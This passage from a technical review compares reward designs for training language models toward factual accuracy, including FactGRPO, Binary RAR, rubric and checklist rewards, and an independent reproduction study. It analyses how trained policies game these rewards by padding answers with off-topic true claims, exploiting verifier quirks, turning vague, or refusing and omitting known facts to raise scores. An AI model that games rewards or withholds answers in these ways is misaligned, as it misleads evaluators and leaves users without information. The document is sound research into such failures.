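| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the factuality term alone, precision and the number of supported claims both rose, but GPT-4o picked the untrained model's answers more often. Adding the detail term raised both measures further and lowered the trained model's win rate to 36.9%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements, which were factually correct but less pertinent to the question. Judged only on precision and supported claims, the policy trained with both terms would look like the best in the table.

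At λ = 0.01, for an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the detail term increases the reward for adding one more true claim by only about 5%. Either small incentives add up over training, or some of the difference between the two runs is chance. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* does not report repeated runs.

The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. A weight of 0.1 may have been enough because padding gains less when more of the claims are already supported. In the example with 10 supported claims out of 20, padding gains 0.17, so it would raise the reward even if it turned a win into a loss. But at 30 out of 40, ten true off-topic claims raise the first term by only 0.05, and losing the comparison lowers the reward by 0.1. In the run with λ = 0.1, the detail term adds another 0.03 to the gain from padding, which nearly cancels the relevance term, and the win rate fell below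 50% again.

The main published model was trained for factuality and relevance with λ = 0, so its reward has no detail term. Compared with the untrained model, its precision is 23.1 points higher, and it makes 23% more supported claims (5.5 more per answer) and half as many unsupported ones. Total claims per answer fell from about 46 to 40. Deleting false claims cannot add supported ones, so the policy must also have written new true statements.

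Behind the averages, results varied widely between test sets. On LongFact, precision rose from 60.0% to 79.4% while the number of supported claims barely changed (36.8 to 37.2), so the policy mainly dropped false claims. On biographies, supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, and the policy won 59.8% of comparisons. This is the paper's best evidence that the policy produces more correct and relevant content. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-vetted questions, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2, but GPT-4o preferred the trained policy only 47.1% of the time, so some of the new claims may be filler.

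Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that a factuality reward leads to much shorter and less detailed answers, but their own run with that reward had the opposite effect. The shortening appeared in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, when they trained the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers. Precision rose by 10.9 points and the number of supported claims fell by a quarter. Picking the most precise answer favours answers with few claims, as it did in Mask-DPO, whereas a policy can raise its FactGRPO score by adding true claims.

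Nobody checked these results by hand or measured how specific the claims were. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the evaluation, although with different language models, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that training may have adapted the policy to VeriScore's quirks. Amatya and colleagues have since rerun the method independently.

### Binary RAR: all or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) removed partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Under their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), an answer earns 1 if the verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

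Binary RAR's training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, filtered to keep those whose replies contained checkable facts. Before training, the researchers searched Google with the text of each original reply and stored up to ten web pages per prompt. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and Qwen3-32B checks the complete answer against them in a single pass. Skipping claim extraction makes this check two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

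The verifier is instructed not to treat omissions as errors and to accept information that the passages don't mention, provided that nothing contradicts it. An invented detail is therefore not penalized if no stored page covers the subject, and "I don't know" receives the full reward.

Padding can't increase the reward under this rule. An answer with an error stays at 0 however many true claims the policy adds, and a correct answer already has the maximum. But brevity can greatly increase the expected reward, because each additional claim lowers it or leaves it unchanged. If each claim has a 90% chance of passing and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims gets a reward of 1 about 12% of the time, an answer with 5 claims gets it 59% of the time, and a refusal always gets it.

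The problem is worse when a weak model writes long answers. The untrained Qwen3-8B got about 21 of the 30 claims in an average biography wrong, so probably few biographies pass in most groups of eight samples. If exactly one passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. The passing biography is likely to be short or to admit ignorance.

Only the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty works against this. Like the drift term in Fine-Grained RLHF, it penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started from, with a weight β. Chen, Asai and colleagues reason that the smallest change that earns the reward is to keep answering where the model is right and to express uncertainty elsewhere. In their experiments, a policy trained with β at 0.001 wrote brief, uninformative answers and won fewer comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares chat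 answers. With β at 0.003, the policy kept its answers detailed. The training settings list 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion one, so the right value apparently depends on the model and has to be found by trial.

### Is a binary reward harder to hack?

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue for a binary score over a continuous one. A continuous score rises slightly with any change the verifier rates higher, such as an extra safe claim or a vaguer phrase, so a policy can increase its reward through many small changes without making any answer correct. A binary score changes only when the last contradiction is removed. It also filters out some noise. If the search finds only irrelevant pages, every answer in the group scores 1 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

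They tested three other versions of the reward, and each lowered the quality of the answers on AlpacaEval. A VeriScore reward converted to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 remained sensitive to style. When the reward was the share of claims that no document contradicts, the policy wrote true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. The first result shows that a binary score is not enough by itself. An answer can pass a threshold of 0.5 with nearly half its claims false, and padding can raise its score above the threshold.

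The argument holds for padding, but the experiment with β = 0.001 shows that a policy can also hack the binary reward by saying less. The two kinds of reward fail in different ways, and each needs another term to prevent its failure.

The comparison with continuous rewards is also less fair than it looks, because the baselines did not include the complete FactGRPO reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues cite FactGRPO as the model for their VeriScore baseline, but they describe that baseline as the share of correct claims, without the relevance term. Its drop on AlpacaEval, from 54.7 to 42.2, therefore repeats the result of FactGRPO's ablation with the factuality reward alone.

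### Fewer errors, mostly through omission

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in per cent. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence does not support. For the short questions in PopQA (facts about entities of varying fame) and GPQA (graduate-level science), it is the share of questions the model answers wrongly when the prompt allows "I don't know".

| Measure | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
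|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, biographies | 76.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | 47.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Hallucination rate, PopQA | 71.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| Hallucination rate, GPQA | 50.0 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| PopQA accuracy when the model must answer | 20.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| GPQA accuracy when the model must answer | 48.2 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
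| Average of ten skill tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR's lead over the VeriScore reward is modest on long answers and disappears on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other real-world topics. The lead is large on short questions, where abstaining earns the full binary reward. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. Its average hallucination rate fell from 66.2% to 37.7% on long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% on short ones, and its average skill score went from 58.7 to 58.2.

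Qwen3-8B's accuracy hardly changed when it had to give an answer, so it had not learned new facts or forgotten old ones. The published figures let us work out what it did when it could abstain.

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8.4% → 55.2% |
| GPQA | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1.2% → 27.5% |

All of the improvement comes from abstention, but the policy abstained disproportionately on questions it had answered wrongly. On PopQA, about 95% of the answers the policy stopped giving were wrong, compared with 78% of all its answers before training. On GPQA the figures are about 83% and 51%. The policy could distinguish doubtful answers to some extent, and the reward trained it to abstain on them.

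The policy showed the same selectivity on biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Cutting claims at random would have left about four correct ones. Almost all the claims that disappeared were false, so the policy was much more selective than Mask-DPO or RLFH. The new biographies are better for readers because they contain nearly the same true information with about 16 fewer errors. They are not more informative, however, because on balance the policy removed errors without replacing them with facts.

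The test counted a claim as a hallucination if the evidence failed to support it, so a policy that had switched to making up obscure claims would have scored badly. Looser checking in training therefore does not explain the gain. On AlpacaEval, the answers became shorter and won about as often as before, with or without the adjustment for length.

The finding that skills were preserved deserves some caution, because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any skill test fell by more than 10%. Training would therefore normally have ended before a large loss could appear in the results table. The VeriScore policy still lost 23% on AlpacaEval, even though they had stopped its training at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to limit the damage.

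### Listing what an answer should contain

A policy this good at omitting doubtful claims can still omit too much, and neither reward includes a list of what a good answer would cover. Researchers have tried two ways of supplying such a list.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, started with a stricter reward than Binary RAR's. The reward, G, is 1 if every factual sentence in an answer is supported and 0 if any is contradicted or unsupported. In early runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

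Their remedy is a rubric for each question, a checklist of up to 25 points that an answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each draft one, and another model merges the drafts. The coverage score C is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer covers, and an answer that covers them all can earn up to 0.2 more for optional points. One of their rewards is 0.5G + 0.5C. Another is 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W, where W is a relevance comparison like FactGRPO's.

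The clearest test is FACTS Grounding, which supplies a document with each question, so these results concern faithfulness to that document. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over two judges. The last column is a rough estimate of the error rate per claim, assuming that all claims within a table row are equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent.

| Training reward | Answers without unsupported sentences | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | Estimated errors per 100 claims |
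|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| G only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| G, detail and relevance | 71% | 55% | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 61% | 72% | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 3.5 |
| C only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 4.8 |

The strict reward nearly doubled the share of clean answers, but it halved the number of claims and lowered coverage by 17 points. The combined rewards raised both the share of clean answers and coverage above the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which higher coverage reduces support. The last column suggests that much of this trade-off comes from the measure, since one bad sentence fails an answer and longer answers have more chances to contain one. Per claim, the combined rewards did at least as well as the strict one. The DeepSeek model produced slightly more clean answers under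 0.5G + 0.5C than under G alone (78% against 76%), and its coverage was 73% instead of 42%.

Under the combined formula, covering another rubric point can be worth some risk of error. Suppose an answer has no errors so far and the rubric has five required points. Covering one more point raises 0.5C by 0.08, while an unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 0.5. The extra point is worth attempting if the risk of an error is below 16%, whereas under G alone it is never worth any risk. But once an answer contains one unsupported sentence, further errors don't lower the reward, so the reward is highest when the answer covers as many points as possible.

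The strict reward also lowered Qwen's win rate on creative writing prompts from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the reward that combined all three signals raised it to 29.2%.

The evidence for rubrics is weaker when models answer from memory. On LongFact, the three-part reward raised the share of clean answers from 17% to 22% and coverage from 25% to 33%. On biographies without a source, Qwen's coverage fell from 39% to under 5% with every reward, including the one that rewarded only coverage. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge, but that does not explain why coverage was eight times higher before training.

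A rubric written by another model may include facts that the policy hasn't learned, and so reward guessing. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building the rubric from the policy's own answers. Before this training, the policy answers each question eight times. A verifier checks every claim against Wikipedia, then duplicates and minor points are removed from the supported claims, leaving a rubric of about ten facts. The policy can produce each of these facts at least some of the time.

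The reward has three main parts. Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the share of correct statements among those that agree with or contradict the checklist. Truthfulness is the average score that a small trained model gives to the claims in the answer. The reward also includes terms for general quality, format and excessive length. Computing the factual rewards requires no web searches and took about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 seconds for a FActScore reward.

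The table shows LongFact results for the base version of Qwen2.5-14B. Recall and F1 use K = 64, and GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons with the untrained model.

| Training reward | Recall@64 | Precision | F1@64 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.614 | 68.5% | 0.637 | – |
| Checklist recall and precision only | 0.729 | 67.2% | 0.695 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.633 | 79.3% | 0.685 | 36.8% |
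| All three | 0.776 | 70.4% | 0.733 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the most precise answers, but GPT-4.1 judged them worse than the untrained model's. Similarly, in FactGRPO's run with the factuality reward alone, precision rose and the number of supported claims didn't fall, but the answers still lost the comparison.

With all three parts, nearly all of the gain is in the number of supported claims. These rose from about 39 to 50 per answer, while unsupported claims rose from roughly 18 to 21, so precision improved by only 2 points. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to judge comprehensiveness as well as factual accuracy, so the high win rates partly reflect longer answers. The policy expresses more of what it had already learned, but its answers contain about as many errors per hundred claims as before.

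Rewarding answers for covering a list of expected content can again encourage padding. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics, and its answers became much longer and contained more incorrect claims. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

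### Omissions have no tokens

A biography of Marie Curie that leaves out her second Nobel Prize may contain no false statements. A span-level penalty, like Mask-DPO's loss, can't count that omission even with a perfect detector, because the answer has no false span to penalize. A score for the whole answer can count it by comparing the answer with a list of expected facts.

A whole-answer score does not necessarily penalize omissions, though. Binary RAR's verifier is instructed to ignore them, and FactGRPO counts them only if they make the answer lose the comparison with the untrained model's answer. The rubric and checklist rewards count omissions directly, but they require a prepared list for every training question.

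A single score also assigns the blame for an error to the whole answer. Even so, the claims that Binary RAR's policy learned to drop were mostly false, so comparing many samples can locate errors well enough to teach a model to omit false claims selectively. BALTO's token-level penalties, however, usually preserved more claims than whole-answer scores did.

Fine-Grained RLHF combined the two kinds of signal by pairing sentence-level factuality rewards with a completeness reward for the whole answer. Li and colleagues name sentence-level rewards as the next step for their checklist method, which so far scores only whole answers.

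## Training models to leave out or soften doubtful claims

Scoring answers against a checklist of expected facts counts every omission as a fault, even though leaving a claim out is often the best result that training can achieve when a model answers from memory. A penalty on false claims adds no new facts, so it can mainly change which stored facts the model recalls and which of them it states.

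In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to leave out what it was unsure of. When the model wrote biographies from memory, this training raised its F1@K score from 39.9 to 49.7. Without the training, it scored 84.4 when the prompt included retrieved documents, which can supply missing facts.

They also derive a rule for when a model should state a claim. Suppose a true claim is worth g to the reader, a false one costs c, and silence is worth nothing. Stating a claim that has a probability p of being true is worth p·g − (1 − p)·c on average, which is positive if

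p > c / (g + c)

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the model should state any claim to which it assigns more than a 50% chance of being true. If a false claim does four times as much harm, that threshold rises to 80%.

The main objection is that the model also drops facts it knew. Even with perfect estimates of how likely each claim is to be true, a threshold of 80% removes claims rated at 70%, and seven in ten of those are correct. A model that underrates its own knowledge will drop more correct claims.

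### Marking which reasoning to trust

Luo and colleagues call their method calibration-aware generation. It applies to models that reason before they answer, and the results concern factual accuracy.

1. The untrained model reasons about a prompt and writes an answer. VeriScore then checks the claims in each sentence of the reasoning against search results.
2. A sentence gets the label "reliable" if the evidence supports at least a share τ of its claims, and "unreliable" if not. Sentences without checkable claims have a label of their own.
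3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts rest only on reliable sentences. Its instructions are to "downweight, soften, or omit" anything that depends on unreliable ones, and to add nothing new.
4. The model trains on about 5,000 examples of labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.

After training, the model writes the labels itself, without a search, so they reflect its own confidence. It has learned to follow them when it answers, though nothing forces it to. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

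The method scored best with τ between 0.4 and 0.5. By the rule above, a threshold of 0.4 makes the penalty for a false claim only two thirds of the reward for a true one. As with FactAlign, F1 favours a lenient penalty like this. A reader who cares more about avoiding errors would want a higher threshold and shorter answers.

The table compares the method with two reinforcement learning baselines. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1, averaged over five sets of long-answer questions.

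| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 / 79.4 / 65.6 | 62.7 / 79.9 / 67.5 | 62.9 / 67.7 / 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 / 78.0 / 65.2 | 64.9 / 81.1 / 69.2 | 63.0 / 80.6 / 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 / 76.2 / 65.8 | 63.8 / 80.7 / 68.5 | 62.6 / 81.0 / 68.1 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8 / 73.1 / 69.1 | 72.5 / 78.8 / 73.1 | 70.4 / 79.0 / 71.8 |

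Calibration-aware generation raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points, while recall fell for both Qwen models. The loss of content is probably larger than the drop in recall, because recall counts supported claims only up to K, the median number across all the models' answers. About half of those answers are at the cap and could lose true claims without any loss of recall. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, yet its recall fell by only about one point. Luo and colleagues published no claim counts, but if recall tracked the number of supported claims exactly, the total number of claims would have fallen by about 15%, far less than the length. Part of that gap may be deleted text that contained no checkable claims.

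The reinforcement learning baselines look weak. The VeriScore reward raised Llama's precision by 0.1 points, compared with 23.1 points in FactGRPO's own experiments. On biographies, Binary RAR lowered Qwen3-8B's precision from 30.7% to 29.6%, although it had greatly reduced the same model's hallucination rate on such prompts in its developers' experiments. So the table shows that calibration-aware generation beat these runs, but it may not show much about how the methods compare at their best. VeriScore also supplied both the training labels and the final scores.

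An ablation gives better evidence that the labels themselves help. Qwen3-14B's F1 on biographies was 43.5 before training, 48.1 after training on the rewritten answers without labels, and 54.7 after training on the rewritten answers with them. Writing down its confidence first seems to help the model choose what to leave out.

### Rewarding refusals and clean answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's reasoning model MiMo-7B with rewards that encourage the models to leave claims out.

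For a short question, a correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0 and a badly formatted one −0.2. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. A long answer earns 1 if a judge finds support in a reference document for every claim, and 0 otherwise. The reward then subtracts up to 0.2 for thin content and 0.2 for formatting errors.

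The penalty for thin content is small compared with the risk of an error. A detailed answer earns a higher expected reward than a bare one only if its chance of being error-free is less than 20 percentage points lower. If each claim has a 90% chance of being correct, as in the Binary RAR example, going from five claims to ten lowers the chance of an error-free answer by 24 points.

The table gives average claims per answer before and after training, calculated from the published totals and accuracies. Biographies and LongFact test factual accuracy, and FACTS Grounding tests faithfulness to a supplied document.

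| Model and test | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answers without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 5% → 44% |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 38% → 73% |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 47% → 79% |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | 1% → 10% |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | 32% → 52% |
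| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 | 35% → 79% |

The case for omission is strongest on biographies, where most claims were false to begin with and nearly everything the models dropped was false. On LongFact, 85% to 90% of the claims were already true, and about three quarters of the net loss was true claims. The same happened on FACTS Grounding, where omission is hardest to defend because the correct facts are in the prompt.

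Qwen's gain in supported claims on biographies may be due to chance. The test had only 100 prompts, and after another training run, in which the judge ignored the reasoning, the model made just 2.7 supported claims per biography. Human readers found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography requests. A refusal counts as an answer without errors, so refusals may account for about 30 of the 44 points in the last column.

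Wang and colleagues call the short answers reward hacking and tried two other remedies. One rewarded answers that a judge considered more informative than the untrained model's, but it didn't meaningfully raise the number of claims. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. It raised the number of claims but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

### One date at three levels of detail

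A model can also make a claim vaguer instead of removing it, which leaves the number of claims unchanged. Suppose a biography has 20 claims, 12 of them supported, and one of the false claims gives the subject's date of birth as 2 May 1874 instead of 14 March 1871. The table shows how the scores change if the model writes something else, assuming that the verifier and the detector make no mistakes.

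| Date of birth in the biography | Precision | F1@20 | Entity detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 1874 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Flags it |
| 14 March 1871 | 0.65 | 0.65 | No flag |
| The 1870s | 0.65 | 0.65 | No flag |
| The nineteenth century | 0.65 | 0.65 | No flag |
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.62 | No flag |

All three measures give the exact date and the century the same score. Precision and F1@20 score the century higher than leaving the date out, so training on either gives a policy an incentive to become vague before it starts omitting claims. Counting entities, as Prasad and colleagues did for RLFR, would reveal this vagueness only if the labeller did not treat "the 1870s" as a date.

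Granularity-aware evaluation gives the three versions different scores. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compares an answer with a list of correct answers ordered from finest to coarsest. A match with entry i earns exp(−λ(i − 1)), where λ sets how quickly the score falls as answers get coarser. If the list contains the three dates above and λ is 0.69, they earn 1, about 0.5 and about 0.25.

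The measure can reveal partial knowledge. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, it gave three different dates, all in 1958. The year was right, so answering with only the year would have been correct.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, base the score on how far a date narrows down a period of 1,000 years. If a correct answer covers w years, it earns

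log(1000 / w) / log(1000 · 365)

A correct answer earns 1 if it gives the exact day, 0.36 if it gives the decade and 0.18 if it gives the century. A wrong answer earns −1 and a refusal 0. Suppose a model is certain of the decade and has a probability p of naming the right day. Naming the day then earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than 0.36 only if p is above 68%. With precision as the reward, the decade would be the better choice for any p below 100%.

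### Training a model to choose the level

Ellinger and Groh trained four models to choose how specific their answers should be, using supervised fine-tuning without a factuality reward. Each model answered each question about the birth or death of a well-known person 20 times. The training target was the most specific answer that at least 16 of the 20 samples shared, or "I don't know" if they shared none. The film director David Lean died on 16 April 1991, and training changed the date of death given by Google's Gemma 4 31B from 20 April 1991 to April 1991.

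The table gives date results for three of the models. Accuracy counts any correct answer, however coarse, and utility is the average score from the formula above, times 100. For the middle column, Ellinger and Groh took the untrained model's answers and shortened any that were more specific than a year to just the year.

| Model | Untrained: accuracy, utility | Shortened to the year: accuracy, utility | Trained: accuracy, utility |
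|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4, −23.8 | 74.5, 15.0 | 69.5, 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0, 20.0 | 84.0, 29.3 | 70.1, 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0, −2.6 | 83.3, 29.9 | 62.6, 15.5 |

Giving only the year is the most accurate policy for all three models. The trained Ministral and Qwen score higher on utility than that policy because they kept exact dates where they were confident, but Gemma does better giving only the year. Samples can also agree on a false claim. All 20 of Gemma's samples gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, and training taught it to give that year, but he was born in 1893.

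For questions that aren't about dates or places, a ranking that puts avoiding errors first can reward nearly empty answers. On questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, Ellinger and Groh ranked correct answers above refusals and refusals above errors, and compared specificity only when both answers were correct. Under that ranking, a generic reply such as "an author" beat each model's answers more often than it lost to them, both before and after training.

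Specificity is also hard to measure in free text. Two annotators who compared 200 pairs of answers agreed on 68% of them before discussing their differences. *Granuscore* (2026), an earlier measure from the same group, estimates specificity without a reference answer. Its agreement with the final human labels was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word count reached 0.38, and combining the two gave 0.48. These comparisons used only the first sentence of each answer.

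*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures how much information remains in long answers after a model has softened its claims. A claim carries more information if it fits fewer people or things, so "born in London" counts for more than "born in England". The model rates its confidence in each claim, and the method replaces doubtful claims with the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. Across a range of thresholds, this balanced errors against retained information up to 36% better than deleting doubtful claims did. The method edits finished answers and involves no training, but researchers could use the same measure to compare a model's answers before and after factuality training.

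Luo and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to soften some claims but did not measure specificity in this way, so their results don't separate softened claims from deleted ones. Wang and colleagues penalized thin answers during training but measured detail in the trained models only by counting claims. Ellinger and Groh point out that a hedge such as "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't tell the reader whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. A checker that ignores the word "probably" would give it the same score as the unhedged date.

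### Lost knowledge and withheld knowledge

When a true claim disappears from a model's answers after training, the model may have lost the fact or may only be leaving it out. If a trained model's biography of Marie Curie no longer mentions polonium, a researcher could ask the model which elements she discovered. A correct reply means that the model had only left the fact out. If the trained model fails and the version from before this training succeeds, training probably damaged the knowledge or the model's access to it. Both models should answer several times, because a single failure may be chance, and neither should have the option of refusing.

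Neither Luo and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran this check on the facts their models omitted. The nearest results come from general short-question tests. Binary RAR's policy was as accurate as the untrained model when it had to answer, which suggests it was withholding facts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the trivia questions in TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, even though it stopped answering about a quarter of the questions. Training had included other questions from the same collection, so some of the gain may come from practice. On the harder SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 2.7% to 1.8%, and the share of questions with neither a right nor a wrong answer rose from 27% to 85%. The model was free to refuse, so these figures can't show whether it had lost the missing facts.

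Wang and colleagues also found that refusal can depend on the prompt. In one run, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. Without that instruction at test time, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. A developer might therefore be able to turn off some of a model's caution by rewording the prompt. Because these questions had no answers, the test can't establish whether the model would also give correct answers it had learned to withhold.

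Ellinger and Groh used a more sensitive test of knowledge to choose some of their training targets. They checked whether the model assigned a correct answer a higher probability than 20 wrong ones of the same kind, under three wordings of the question. Running this test before and after factuality training, on the claims that disappeared, could find facts that a model still ranks first but no longer includes in its answers.

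## Five methods retrained and compared by an independent group

Nearly all the results so far come from the researchers who developed the method, and the verifier that supplied the training signal often also produced the scores. In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues, from the company Factiverse and three European universities, published an independent rerun of five methods. They repeated each method in its original setup, then used all five to train the same model and scored the results in the same way. The trained models answer from memory, so the results concern factual accuracy.

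Two of the five are FactAlign and FactGRPO. The other three are FLAME, KnowRL and FAITH.

- **FLAME.** Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first fine-tune a model on its own answers to questions of fact and on human answers to everything else. They then apply DPO to two sets of answer pairs, one ranked by how well each answer follows the instruction and the other by the share of its facts that are correct.
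- **KnowRL.** Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, train reasoning models on short questions with GRPO, after a supervised warm-up that they call a cold start. A correct answer earns +2, a refusal +1 and a wrong answer −1, with a bonus of up to 1 for supported facts in the reasoning behind a wrong answer.
- **FAITH.** Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, sample six answers to each question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and whether it gives it consistently, and they write this estimate into the prompt in words. PPO then trains the model on correctness plus an amount that depends on the estimate, and a second model corrects the answers with the help of Wikipedia passages.

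Only FactAlign uses sentence-level labels. The other four methods give each answer one score, so the study mainly tests whether factuality training works, rather than whether training on parts of an answer helps.

### Repeating the original experiments

The table compares published and reproduced results. Their absolute scores differ because judges, test sets and retrieval systems have changed, so the gains are more informative.

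| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography FActScore, gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, AlpacaEval win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama-3-8B model, gain in F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained Gemma-2B, gain in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
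| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO, supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH, gain in precision from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME's factuality gain at about half its published size. They retrained the original 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, and FLAME scored 54.2 on biographies, against 51.6 for standard training (supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO for helpfulness alone). FLAME mostly helps by losing less accuracy in fine-tuning than standard training does. In Lin and colleagues' own results, the model scored 53.1 before any fine-tuning, when the prompt included five example biographies, and 47.9 after FLAME. Standard training makes biographies longer and adds errors. It produced 35.0 false facts per biography, against 28.5 for FLAME, with similar numbers of correct facts (24.6 and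 25.9). Lin and colleagues also noticed that FLAME's model gave less detail about a little-known person.

Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce Lin and colleagues' claim that the gain comes with no loss of helpfulness. A language model judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's in 37.7% of comparisons, or 38.6% after adjusting for length, compared with the 51.2% Lin and colleagues had reported. Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, and OpenAI has retired the judge they used, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes for both. With a single training run, they can't tell whether the substitutes caused the gap.

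FactAlign's released model did improve on its base. Over 190 questions, supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0, while the total hardly changed (46.0 and 45.2). Deleting claims could not have caused the rise in supported claims. The gain is about a third of the published one, but its 95% interval, from 1.3 to 4.2 points, excludes zero, and a second test with Wikipedia passages instead of web search gave a gain of 3.1. This is the study's best evidence for a method with sentence-level labels, but it doesn't show that those labels caused the gain, because the released model also learned from labels on whole answers and from general preference data.

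The retrained version got worse. Amatya and colleagues ran three rounds on Gemma-2B without the general preference data, which Huang and Chen had found essential. The answers shortened from 705 words to 593, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims increased faster than supported ones.

### KnowRL's higher score from fewer answers

The KnowRL result reproduces almost exactly, but it means little because SimpleQA accuracy in this comparison leaves out refusals. On 500 questions, the untrained model refused 10.2% and got 9 of the remaining 449 right, which is 2.0%. The released KnowRL model refused 93.0% and got 2 of the remaining 35 right, which is 5.7%. Accuracy nearly tripled even though the model gave fewer correct answers. The trained model also gave 33 wrong answers instead of 440, which some users would value, but it would rarely answer their questions.

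In a later version of their work, Ren and colleagues report wrong answers and refusals separately. Training cut wrong answers on SimpleQA from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%, so the share of correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. When they changed the reward for refusing from +1 to −1, the model gave 78.7% wrong answers and 20.3% refusals. The whole reduction in wrong answers on this test therefore depended on the reward for refusing.

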